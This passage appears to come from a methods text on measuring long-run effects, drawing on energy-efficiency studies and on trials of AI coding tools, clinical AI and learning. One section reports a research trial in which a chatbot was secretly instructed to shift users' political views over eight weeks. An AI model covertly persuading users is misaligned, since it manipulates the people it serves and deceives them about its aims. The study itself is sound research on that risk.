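$$\text{effect} = (\text{new} - \text{old})_{\text{California}} - (\text{new} - \text{old})_{\text{other states}}$$

Suppose newer houses use 20% less gas than older ones in California and 15% less elsewhere. Something other than California's codes must explain the 15%, which leaves 5 percentage points for the codes. The method removes the effect of anything that makes new houses differ from old ones throughout the country. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the codes the gap would have been the same in both places.

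| Comparison | Electricity | Natural gas |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older Californian houses, after adjustment | 10 to 15% lower in houses built after about 1990 | Up to 25% lower in houses built after 1990 |
| Response to hot or cold months | Rises faster in newer houses | Rises more slowly in newer houses |
| New–old gap in California and in other states | No larger in California | No larger in California (gas and fuel oil together) |

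Levinson concluded that savings fell well short of the projections in every comparison. The third comparison is the least favourable to the codes, but it measures only what California gained beyond its neighbours. Other states also had codes, although less strict ones, and manufacturers who developed better windows for California could sell them in Nevada.

### How large a saving should anyone have expected?

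An earlier version, *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Really Save?* (Levinson, 2014), made a stronger claim. It concentrated on electricity and reported "no evidence" that houses built under the codes used less of it. Energy Innovation (2015), an energy policy organisation, called the analysis inconclusive because it left out natural gas, the most common energy source in Californian buildings. The published article analyses both gas and electricity, so this objection mostly no longer applies.

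The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), a research and advocacy group, raised an objection about electricity that has held up better. Its *California building codes* (2015) estimated that air conditioning accounts for about 10% of household electricity in the state. If codes cut that use by 30%, a house's total electricity use falls by 3%. ACEEE attributes perhaps two of those three points to efficiency standards for air conditioners, which also apply when someone replaces the unit in an old house. New and old houses would then differ by only about 1% in electricity use.

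These are rough guesses, but the published results support the objection. Levinson could not statistically distinguish a 10 to 15% difference in electricity use from zero, so the same comparison could hardly detect a 1% difference. In the same regression, each extra refrigerator was associated with about 21% more electricity use. A small error in recording a household's appliances could therefore hide a 1% effect.

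The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, disputed the projection itself. In its *How Much Energy Do Building Energy Codes Really Save?*, David Goldstein, who had taken part in the Commission's proceedings, argued that 80% described what codes could eventually achieve. He recalled an expected saving of about 15% of regulated energy from the standards proposed at the time, and 10 to 15% from each later revision. If each step saved 13%, an 80% reduction would take about twelve steps, and Levinson's data stop in 2009. Goldstein's memory is weaker evidence than the 77% figure in the 1980 analysis, though that analysis may describe stricter rules than the state adopted and enforced.

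NRDC also dates the first code to 1975. This matters because gas use was already falling among houses built before 1978, and Levinson did not credit that decline to the codes. ACEEE objected that the earlier trend might not have continued. In the 2014 version, after adjustment, houses from 1975–77 used 7.7 million British thermal units (about 2,250 kWh) less gas a year than houses built before 1940, but houses from 1970–74 already used 6.5 million less. Codes that began in 1975 can therefore explain only a small part of the early decline. ACEEE's objection still stands, because nobody knows whether the decline would have continued without codes.

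Goldstein's most useful criticism is about adjusting for things the policy itself changed, which hides any effect the policy had through them. According to NRDC, the early codes practically banned electric resistance heating and so moved new houses to gas. Levinson excluded houses with electric heating or hot water and attributed their decline to the end of a marketing campaign. If the codes caused that decline, excluding those houses discards one of the codes' effects. Adding them back made little difference, but in the 2014 version those regressions still adjusted for the type of heating. Adjusting for air conditioning raises the same problem, because a code that makes cooling cheaper may persuade builders to install it.

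### What hourly meters added

In *Residential Building Codes Do Save Energy*, Novan, Smith and Zhou (2022) used hourly electricity readings from 158,112 houses in Sacramento. They estimate that houses built shortly after 1978 use on average 8 to 13% less electricity for cooling than comparable houses built shortly before.

Hourly readings make it easier to separate cooling from other electricity use. Suppose a house uses 0.8 kWh between five and six o'clock on a mild evening and 2.8 kWh in the same hour of a very hot one. The extra 2 kWh is mostly cooling. An annual bill combines that cooling with the electricity used by the refrigerator and lights all year, including eight months when nobody turns on the air conditioner. If cooling is 10% of electricity use, a 10% cut in cooling takes 1% off the bill, about the size of the effect that ACEEE had said Levinson was trying to find.

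The choice of houses probably mattered as well. Levinson's second comparison also used the weather to isolate cooling, and it suggested the opposite. But it compared houses from the 1990s with houses from before 1940, across a whole state. Two houses built in Sacramento in 1976 and 1979 will usually have similar floor plans and trees of similar height, and their owners have had decades to replace the air conditioners. Narrowing the comparison removes such confounders even if nobody has measured them.

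Novan and colleagues also ask a narrower question than Levinson. They estimate how the first codes affected cooling, while Levinson asked how decades of codes affected total energy use. An 8 to 13% saving on cooling is consistent with ACEEE's small expected effect and with Levinson's view that officials projected far too much, but it contradicts the claim that there is no evidence the codes save electricity. Novan and colleagues also found that the estimated savings were large enough relative to the projected cost for the policy to pass a cost-benefit test, so a policy can be worth having even when its savings fall far short of the forecast.

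### A saving that changed with age

Comparing houses on either side of a date introduces a problem of its own, because the houses built after a recent change are also the newest. Levinson calls the year of construction a house's vintage, to distinguish it from its age. The three quantities are tied together:

$$\text{age} = \text{survey year} - \text{vintage}$$

In a survey from a single year, all ten-year-old houses were built at the same time, so a researcher cannot tell whether they use little energy because of the building code then in force or because their window seals are still in good condition. Surveys from several years help because they include ten-year-old houses built under different codes.

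Levinson's 2014 version gave an example from California, which tightened its codes in 2001. In the 2003 survey, after adjustment, houses built from 2001 onwards used 12% less electricity than houses built in 1998–2000. In the 2009 survey, the difference was zero. Perhaps some of the first owners had not finished moving in or bought all their appliances by the 2003 survey.

Levinson suspected the same of a Florida study, Jacobsen and Kotchen's *Are Building Codes Effective at Saving Energy?* (2013). Florida tightened its code in March 2002, and the new code encouraged windows that let in less of the sun's heat (NBER, same title). The study compared bills for about 2,200 Gainesville houses built within three years of the change (Pro Builder, *Study of homes in Gainesville, Fla., quantifies impact of codes on energy*, 2014). Houses built after the change used 4% less electricity and 6% less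 gas. Jacobsen and Kotchen estimated that an average owner would recover the extra building cost in 6.4 years, but they had only three years of bills.

Levinson predicted that re-examining the same houses later would show no difference. Kotchen did this in *Do Building Energy Codes Have a Lasting Effect on Energy Consumption?* (2015), later published as *Longer-Run Evidence on Whether Building Energy Codes Reduce Residential Energy Consumption* (2017). With 11 years of bills, the electricity saving had disappeared, as Levinson predicted, but the gas saving had doubled. Houses performing well simply because they are new would not explain the larger gas saving.

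Kotchen concluded that the total saving still met or exceeded the forecast. Rough arithmetic shows how. The first study found monthly savings of 48 kWh of electricity and 1.5 therms of gas. A therm is about 29 kWh, so the gas saving was about 44 kWh and the total was 92. If the electricity saving falls to zero and the gas saving doubles, the total is 88. However, electricity costs more per unit than gas and takes more fuel to produce. If we count each kWh of electricity as three, as Scofield did for the LEED offices, the total falls from 188 to 88. Someone who looked only at the combined energy saving would miss that the electricity saving had disappeared.

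### Dividing up a shortfall in Illinois

The Californian and Florida studies estimate the size of the savings. *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) also investigates why savings fell short of predictions. It covers more than 9,800 homes in an Illinois programme that insulates low-income families' houses and replaces their furnaces. Before the work, an auditor measures the house and a computer model predicts the saving from each possible improvement, without using the household's past energy bills.

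Christensen and colleagues did have the homes' energy bills, and used them in an event study, which lines up cases by the date of the change and follows each from before to after. A machine-learning model used the weather and each home's characteristics to predict how much energy the home would have used without the energy-saving work. The realised saving was this prediction minus actual use. On average, homes achieved about 51% of the projected saving. Earlier results from other programmes were 38% in a Michigan trial, 58% in Wisconsin and 73% in Massachusetts.

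They then estimated how much each of three causes could contribute to the shortfall:

- Bias in the engineering model could explain up to 41%. The model overestimated wall insulation in particular, and the shortfall was about 20 percentage points larger in homes where the programme spent over $1,500 on it.
- Workmanship could explain up to 43%, which is the reduction Christensen and colleagues would expect if every contractor performed like the best 5%. They predicted each contractor's quality from earlier years' results, so that a contractor who happened to get easy houses this year would not look skilled.
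- The rebound effect, in which people use more heating because efficiency has made it cheaper, could explain up to 6%. This estimate came from how energy use varied with the outdoor temperature.

Of every 100 units of projected savings, 49 did not appear. The three upper limits correspond to about 20, 21 and 3 of the missing units. Together they equal 90% of the shortfall, but they may overlap, since a poor contractor may also be the reason that wall insulation saves less than projected. Christensen and colleagues looked for this overlap and found it small. For wall insulation, the best and worst fifths of contractors differed by 2.1 percentage points, compared with an average shortfall of 30.

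The workmanship figure uses the top 5% of contractors as its standard, but a programme cannot hire only from that group. The share would be lower if the standard were a merely competent contractor. The rebound estimate is the most surprising of the three, because engineers readily blame occupants. In these homes, families turning up the heat can account for very little of the gap, and more accurate predictions and better supervision of contractors would narrow it far more than changing occupants' behaviour would.

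### Software projects that adopt coding agents

For AI agents, the closest counterpart to these studies is Agarwal, He and Vasilescu's *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a study of open-source repositories, where software projects publicly store their code and its history. Coding agents contribute through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Agarwal and colleagues dated adoption to the month of a repository's first pull request by an agent. Most repositories adopted agents between April and July 2025.

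They separated 401 repositories in which an agent was the first AI tool to leave any trace from 117 in which programmers had already used AI-assisted editors, accepting or rejecting suggestions while typing. They matched each adopting repository with up to three others that used the same programming language and had a similar estimated chance of adopting, based on past activity.

Repositories adopted agents at different times, so Agarwal and colleagues could use a refined form of difference-in-differences. They fitted a model using only the months in which a repository had no agent, including data from repositories that never adopted one. The model then predicted what each adopter would have done without the agent. Suppose a project usually had 40 commits (saved changes) a month before adopting an agent, and in July activity drops by 10% in projects without agents. The model would predict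 36 commits for July. If the project records 49, the estimated effect is +36%. Simpler versions of the method can misestimate the effect because they compare late adopters with early ones, even while the agent's effect on the early adopters is still growing.

The table gives average effects after adoption, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Static-analysis warnings are possible faults that a checking program flags, and cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow.

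| Outcome | Agent was the first AI tool | AI-assisted editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% (23 to 51%) | +3% (−14 to 23%) |
| Lines added | +77% (44 to 116%) | −6% (−35 to 36%) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% (7 to 29%) | +19% (−5 to 49%) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% (20 to 51%) | +43% (14 to 79%) |

The changes over time are more troubling than the averages. In the first group, commits rose by about 111% in the month of adoption and lines added by 216%. Six months later, lines added were still up, but by less. Complexity grew from 21% above the prediction in the first month to about 49% by the fifth. In the second group, commits rose by 16 to 28% for about three months but were roughly 35% below the prediction by month six, while complexity stayed high. A manager who judged the agent after one month would have seen most of the benefit but less than half of the rise in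 complexity.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the result as a lasting burden on maintenance in both groups. The evidence is fairly good for complexity, but the interval for warnings in the second group includes zero. The second group is also small, with only 73 comparison repositories, so its estimates for speed are compatible with either a useful gain or a loss. The study also does not show that earlier AI use caused the difference between the groups. Projects in the second group were more popular, with a median of 423 stars (users' bookmarks) against 68 in the first, and a large project may take longer to review changes from any source.

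In the second group, complexity was already significantly above the prediction two months before the first agent pull request. Agents could not have affected the code before they were adopted, so either some adoption dates are wrong or these projects were already changing in ways that the projects they were compared with were not. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences isolated but concerning.

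Matching teams on past activity does not account for their plans. If a team adopts an agent because it is about to write a large new feature, commits and complexity will rise together regardless of what the agent contributes. The study also required at least ten agent pull requests from each adopter, which excludes projects that tried an agent twice and gave up. Finally, it adjusted for code size, which the agent increases. As with heating in California, that adjustment could remove part of the effect it was meant to isolate.

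### Doctors working without the AI again

Adoption can also change the people who use a system. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) is a study of four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool points out possible growths on the screen during an examination of the bowel. Doctors then used it in only some examinations, depending on the date.

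The researchers compared only examinations done without the tool, from the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. That share fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of the tool made the doctors less attentive when they had to work without it.

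Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the clinics' total number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might also find fewer growths. In examinations with the tool, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the earlier rate without it. Because the tool is supposed to help, this lower rate suggests that the patients, the workload or something else had changed for everyone, although deskilling severe enough to outweigh the tool's benefit would produce the same pattern.

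The study would have been much stronger if it had included four similar clinics that had not adopted the tool. If their detection rate had dropped by 4 points over the same winter, only 2 of the 6 points could be attributed to the AI. Without such clinics, a before-and-after comparison treats every change between autumn and winter as an effect of the tool.

### Records from before the change

The repository study was possible because version-control software keeps every earlier state of a project. In late 2025, Agarwal and colleagues could still calculate how complex the code had been before anyone planned a study. The Illinois programme had its households' old bills, although its prediction model didn't use them. Levinson had no bills from the 1970s and had to infer the codes' effect from houses that were already decades old.

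Most organisations that deploy agents are closer to Levinson's position. Suppose an insurer introduces an agent to settle claims and starts logging disputed settlements on the same day. A year later it knows that customers dispute 4% of settlements, but not whether they used to dispute 3% or 6%. To find out, it would need at least a year of earlier records, because claims after winter storms may differ from claims in summer, and those records would have to use the same definition of a dispute.

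An organisation with several branches can also stagger adoption itself. If the insurer has twelve branches and introduces the agent in three of them each quarter, starting in January, it can use the branches still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the agent. Drawing lots for the order prevents the keenest managers from going first. But once the last three branches adopt in October, there are none left to compare with, so the design can measure effects over at most nine months, and only in the first three branches. To detect a fault that takes two years to surface, the insurer would have to keep some branches waiting that long.

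These studies need accurate dates for the changes they examine. Researchers still disagree about whether California's codes began in 1975 or 1978. If a supplier replaces the model behind the agent without announcing it, the insurer may not know when the change happened.

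## Randomised trials with long follow-up

A randomised trial of slow effects needs some people to go without the change for years, and those who want it may not agree to wait. Three economists working in Michigan ran such a trial without refusing anyone the change.

### Free insulation in Michigan

The Weatherization Assistance Program is the largest American programme for making homes more energy efficient. Since 1976 it has served more than 7 million low-income households, providing improvements such as insulation, draught-sealing and new furnaces. An auditor first enters details of each house into a computer model called NEAT, and the programme pays only for improvements whose projected savings at least cover their cost. The work in Michigan cost just over $5,000 per home on average, and the families paid nothing.

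Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, measured how much of the projected saving households achieved. Comparing participating families with others would have been misleading because the two groups already differed. Applicants have to produce utility bills, earnings records and the deeds to the house, and local agencies give priority to households with children, elderly people or high energy use. The researchers also could not bar eligible families from a federal programme, so they randomised which households were encouraged to apply.

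The researchers chose 8,648 households at random from 34,161 that appeared to be eligible, and hired a canvassing firm to persuade them to apply. Between March 2011 and February 2012, the canvassers made nearly 7,000 first visits and more than 9,000 personal phone calls. They also helped people assemble their documents and sometimes drove them to the agency. The researchers did not contact the other households, which could still apply. The table covers the 28,888 households they could match to utility records.

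| | Not encouraged | Encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 21,339 | 7,549 |
| Applied | 2% | About 15% |
| Received an energy audit | About 1% | About 6% |
| Had the work done | Under 1% | About 6% |

The campaign cost about $475,000, or more than $1,000 for each encouraged home that had the work done. The researchers spent more than they had planned because few people were applying early on. They then followed the households' energy bills until May 2014, which gave them roughly two to three years of readings after the work in most homes.

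### How encouragement identifies an effect

Because chance decided whom the canvassers visited, the two groups should have used about the same amount of energy if there had been no campaign. Any later difference is an effect of the encouragement. But most encouraged households never had the work done, so the average difference between the groups greatly understates what the work did for those that had it. The researchers correct for this by dividing:

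$$\text{effect of the work} = \frac{\text{difference in energy use between the groups}}{\text{difference in the share of homes improved}}$$

Suppose the encouraged group uses 1% less energy than the other group, and encouragement raised the share of improved homes by 5 percentage points. If those extra homes account for the whole difference, their energy use must have fallen by 1% / 0.05 = 20%. These round numbers are close to the Michigan result, which Fowlie and colleagues estimated by applying the same idea in a regression on monthly bills.

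The division is valid only if encouragement affects energy use solely by getting homes improved. A canvasser who talks about heating bills might also prompt a family to turn down the thermostat. Fowlie and colleagues found no effect on energy use among encouraged households that never had the work, but they could not run the same check on households that did. The method also assumes that no family refused the work because of the campaign.

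The result describes only households that take part only if encouraged (compliers). Families who would have applied anyway may save a different amount. When Fowlie and colleagues compared improved homes with those of applicants still waiting for the work, they found a saving of only 8 to 10%. This may be because the families who needed persuading lived in homes where the work could save more. The researchers think a more likely explanation is errors in the agencies' records of which homes had the work, because such errors would shrink the estimate from the simple comparison but not the experimental one.

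Chance could also explain the difference, because low take-up makes the experimental estimate imprecise. Dividing by the 0.05 difference in take-up multiplies both the effect and its uncertainty by 20. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a trial with this difference in take-up needs about 400 times as many households for the same precision as one in which everyone does as assigned. Even with 28,888 households, the standard error on the 20% saving was 8 percentage points, giving a 95% interval of about 4 to 36%. That interval includes the 8 to 10% from the simple comparison.

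### A third of the projected saving

The improved homes saved about 17 million British thermal units (5,000 kWh) a year, while NEAT had projected 56 million for the same households, more than three times the actual saving. An earlier version of the study, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015), put the ratio at about 2.5, and people still quote that figure. The measured saving was almost the same in that version, at 17.2 million, so the ratio rose because the projected saving increased from 43.7 to 56 million.

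Without the work, these homes would have used about 90 million units a year. The interval of 4 to 36% therefore corresponds to an annual saving of about 4 to 32 million units, and even the upper end is well below both projections. The experiment is strong evidence that the model overestimated the savings, but weaker evidence of the size of the overestimate.

The families' bills fell by about $230 a year. If the savings last 16 years, the average expected life of the improvements, they are worth $2,349 today at a 6% annual discount rate. The work cost $4,585 per home among these households. Under other reasonable lifetimes and discount rates, the savings come to 31 to 76% of the cost. A household that paid for the work itself would earn a return of −2.3% a year. The return to society as a whole was −7.8% a year, even after counting the reduction in pollution.

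These calculations extrapolate 16 years of savings from two or three years of bills. In the simple comparison of applicants, the savings held steady for nearly three years, but after that insulation may settle and furnaces may wear out.

### Did the families turn up the heat?

The rebound effect was an obvious possible explanation, since poor families who had been living in the cold might have spent some of the savings on more heating. Most researchers infer rebound when savings fall short of the engineering model's prediction, which assumes that the model was right. Fowlie and colleagues instead sent surveyors to measure indoor temperatures with thermometers.

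On cold days in March and April 2013, the surveyors tried to contact 6,400 households that had applied to the programme. They recorded the thermostat setting in 899 homes and the air temperature in 688. The improved homes were about 0.7°F (0.4°C) warmer than the others, but their thermostats were set about 0.6°F lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the difference in air temperature fell almost to zero when the researchers removed extreme readings.

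The interval for indoor temperature includes increases of up to about 1.5°F. The researchers estimate that each extra degree costs an improved home $1.67 a month in winter, so 1.5°F would cost about $15 over six months. The families' bills fell by about $420 a year less than NEAT had projected, so warmer rooms can explain very little of the shortfall. However, the survey was not randomised, and most people who answered the door did not let the surveyors take temperatures. The surveyors also could not tell from one reading whether a family had started heating a bedroom it used to leave cold.

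The model is a more promising explanation. NEAT's estimate of the homes' gas use before any work began was more than 25% too high. An auditor with the previous year's bills could have found that error on the first visit. Correcting it would narrow the gap but not close it. If projected savings shrink in proportion to the home's original energy use, correcting a 25% overestimate lowers the projection from 56 million units to about 45 million, still more than twice the measured saving.

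### What the critics accepted and what they disputed

The experiment's estimate of energy savings has drawn less criticism than the conclusions based on it. NRDC's *Two weeks on, a "WAP-up" on that E2e weatherization study* praised the encouragement design and found no problem with the estimate. The Department of Energy's *Getting It Right* (2015) also accepted savings of 10 to 20% and agreed there was essentially no rebound.

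Nadel, the executive director of ACEEE, objected that too few of the experimental homes had the work done to give useful statistics. The concern is reasonable, since only about 450 of the 7,549 homes (about 6%) had it done. But the interval already reflects the small number, and it excludes both zero savings and the savings that NEAT projected.

Much of the anger was about a press release headline claiming that residential energy efficiency costs double its benefits. ACEEE's *Residential energy efficiency works* (2015) pointed out that the experiment covered one programme for poor households in part of one state. Utilities also subsidise light bulbs and efficient appliances, which cost far less per unit of energy saved. Fowlie told the Washington Post that she would not feel comfortable generalising from Michigan. The critics were right on this point. Random assignment does not solve the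 problem, because it makes the two groups similar to each other but not representative of households in general.

ACEEE also objected to the timing, because during the study the government was putting large amounts of stimulus money into the programme, and agencies had to hire inexperienced staff and spend quickly. Fowlie and colleagues answered that a slump in house-building might have made skilled contractors easier to find. They found no relationship between a contractor's experience and the share of projected savings achieved. But their measure of experience was imperfect, and the Illinois study, which had better contractor data, found that workmanship mattered a great deal.

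Arithmetic can partly settle the dispute over cost. According to the Department of Energy, about 15% of the spending went on health and safety, such as repairing dangerous wiring, and should not count against energy savings. Removing it lowers the cost from $4,581 to $3,894 per home. The department also argued for assuming that energy prices will rise, which would add about 10% to the savings. With that increase and a low discount rate of 3%, savings come to about $3,240 per home, still less than the reduced cost.

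The department also argued that typical homes in the programme have much larger energy bills than those in the experiment. A 20% saving would be worth about 60% more in such homes, enough to make the work cost-effective. But the department's own national evaluation of the same period found an average saving of 12%, worth $223 a year, slightly less than the $235 that Fowlie and colleagues reported in 2015. Homes with larger bills apparently did not save the same percentage.

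The department concluded that the programme's total benefits were four times its costs once health and safety were included. E2e, the research group behind the Michigan experiment, judged that the evaluation rested on dubious assumptions and invalid extrapolations. For instance, the evaluation valued the deaths prevented at nearly $5,000 per home, a large figure to base on a survey that only asked whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot. The experiment doesn't settle what these benefits are worth, because energy bills can't be used to tell whether a new smoke detector saved a life.

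NRDC raised a different objection to the comparison with NEAT, that agencies use the model to rank improvements, not to measure savings. Overstating every saving by the same factor would not change the ranking, but the programme also uses NEAT to decide whether an improvement is worth buying. If NEAT projects savings of $1.50 per dollar spent and the real figure is 50 cents, the programme will buy an improvement it should have rejected.

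### AI-assisted code in other people's hands

Trials of AI tools usually measure how fast people work or how much they produce at the time. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with an AI assistant is harder for the next person to change. The trial had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new developers received one of the resulting programs at random and had to extend it without AI.

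The second group took about as long whichever kind of code they inherited, and the quality of the code they produced did not differ significantly. A small trial can miss a real difference, but Borg and colleagues also estimated the range of plausible effects and concluded that any benefit to the next developer was at most small and very uncertain. They saw no consistent warning signs of harm. In the first phase, the median completion time had been about 31% shorter for people who used AI.

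Random assignment in the second phase made the groups of new developers comparable, but not the groups of original developers. Borg and colleagues describe the first-phase results as observational. If the stronger programmers tended to use AI, their skill could have hidden some damage to the code.

The result seems to conflict with the rise in complexity that Agarwal and colleagues found after open-source projects adopted agents, but the two studies looked at different tools and different amounts of use. Borg and colleagues ran their trial in late 2024, when most AI assistants completed lines of code or answered questions, and each program changed hands once. A project that accepts an agent's changes for six months may build up problems that would never appear after one added feature. The trial design would work just as well with agents, and a third or fourth handover would test whether problems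 accumulate.

### Students tested after 45 days

Long follow-up matters in studies of learning because a student who hands in a good assignment may remember little of it. In *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), André Barcaui reported a trial in which 120 undergraduates studied either with free use of ChatGPT or by traditional methods. In a surprise test 45 days later, the students who had used ChatGPT answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, and the others answered 68.5% correctly.

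Assessing the students' coursework could easily have missed this difference. But a single late test does not show whether the ChatGPT group forgot faster or had learned less in the first place. Students who learned too little need a different way to study, while those who forgot may only need to revise. The result also applies only to unrestricted use of ChatGPT, so a tutor program that asks questions and withholds answers might do better or worse.

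### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Long trials can also provide evidence in a system's favour. Many people fear that a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to change users' political opinions a little at a time, the kind of harm that Li and colleagues describe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to test this possibility in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

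The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used a chatbot for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

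| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. An evaluator who tested only the open conversation would have overestimated the effect of the hidden campaign about tenfold, so short tests can overestimate a harm as well as miss it.

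One reason for the small effect was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the hidden-persuasion group had encountered the chatbot's arguments. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Velez and colleagues then corrected for this as the Michigan economists had, by dividing the effect of being assigned to the hidden campaign by the increase in exposure it caused. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment raised the share who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on people who met one was about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, so rarity cannot fully explain the small effect. The arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words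 on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

More exposure to the arguments did not seem to increase their effect. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the subject would arise. The third of users with the highest predictions encountered more than twice as many arguments as the third with the lowest, but their opinions did not shift more.

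Users in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They used it about as much as the others did during the trial, but a company that pushed harder would risk driving users away.

These findings apply to only one method of persuasion over one period. The researchers gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and did not train the model to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might have been wary. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which they expected opinions to change easily, so a campaign on a more familiar issue might achieve even less.

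Eight weeks is also a short time, since people may use a chatbot for years. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect, but they were too imprecise to rule it out. A steady rise to 0.034 over eight weeks would add about 0.004 a week, while each weekly estimate had a standard error of nearly 0.02. If growth continued at that rate, the effect would reach about 0.22 after a year. The trial gives no evidence that this would happen, but only a longer trial could rule it out.

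### Developers who would not work without AI

A trial also depends on the comparison group's willingness to stay in it. METR ran into this problem with two trials of AI tools for programmers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. If no tasks had been done without AI, the only evidence would have been the developers' mistaken impression that AI had saved them time.

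METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

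One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose a developer has one such task and four others that take ten hours each with or without AI. All five would take 60 hours by hand and 42 with AI, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the other four, the trial finds no saving. Random assignment makes that result valid for the four submitted tasks, but not for all five.

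Other problems made the figures harder to interpret. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from working without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Based on interviews as well as the data, METR believes AI tools probably speed developers up now, and by more than in early 2025. It considers its own trial only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. The true gain is probably larger than the estimates because some tasks and people were missing from the trial, but developers' own accounts cannot be used to work out how much larger, given how wrong they were in the first trial.

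METR is considering several remedies, including shorter trials with better pay and tasks that the researchers choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

An encouragement design would let everyone keep their tools. A company could offer intensive training in coding agents to half its developers, chosen at random, and compare the two groups a year later. This works only while many developers who don't use agents could still be persuaded to start. If 95% of the developers already use agents every day, training can raise that share by at most 5 points, and the company would have the same difficulty as the Michigan researchers, with far fewer people to study. It would have been easier to set aside a comparison group before the tools became popular.

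### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a set of people or sites kept without a change so that the change's long-run effect can be measured. The organisation chooses the group at random before launch, gives the change to everyone else, and keeps comparing the two groups. It can then measure the late outcome directly instead of relying on a surrogate outcome, but only once that outcome has occurred.

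Google used long experiments of this kind to study how people respond to ads. Showing more ads brings in more money at first, but users who see poor ones may learn to ignore them all. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) describes a way to separate this learning from the immediate effect. For some weeks or months, one random group of users sees the new arrangement of ads and another sees the old. Then both groups see the same ads. If the first group now clicks less often, the difference must come from habits its members formed earlier, because the groups differ only in the ads they saw before.

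Hohnhold and colleagues found that users' willingness to click depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen before. Google used the findings to halve the number of advertisements in its mobile search results. A short experiment would have shown the immediate loss of revenue, and Google would probably have rejected the change.

The same final step would be useful for AI agents. Suppose half of a company's accountants work with an agent for a year while the other half work without it. If both halves then process the same invoices by hand for a week, any difference in their errors shows how a year with the agent affected the first half's skills. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison group.

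Members of a holdout group go without whatever benefit the system brings. Suppose a company has a million subscribers and a new assistant is worth $2 a month to each. Withholding it from 1% of them for a year loses 10,000 × $2 × 12 = $240,000 in value, besides the expense of maintaining the old version. If 80% of subscribers normally renew, the company can reliably detect a difference in the renewal rate of about 1.1 percentage points with a holdout group of that size. To detect a difference half as large, it would need a group about four times the size and would lose about four times as much value.

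The comparison also fails if the change reaches the holdout group indirectly. Two programmers who work on the same code are both affected by whatever an agent adds to it, even if only one of them uses the agent. The company would have to withhold the agent from whole teams with separate code, and a company with 10,000 programmers may have only a few hundred such teams. Staff without an approved assistant may also use one on their own phones, in which case the company will unknowingly be comparing one AI system with another.

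### When nobody should have to wait

Withholding a system becomes harder to justify as evidence builds up that it helps. If a hospital's sepsis alarm turned out to save lives in the first six months, keeping half the wards without it for another two years to study its long-run effects would be hard to defend. Medical researchers usually set rules in advance for stopping a trial early, and a company with a holdout group could do the same. Urgent repairs should also reach the holdout group. An insurer that discovers its old claims system is rejecting valid claims has to fix it in every branch, including those set aside for comparison.

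Scarcity sometimes removes the ethical problem. The Michigan agencies had more applicants than they could serve, and some families waited over a year. If a provider has to make some people wait anyway, a lottery among equally needy applicants harms nobody and creates a comparison group, though only until the last applicants are served.

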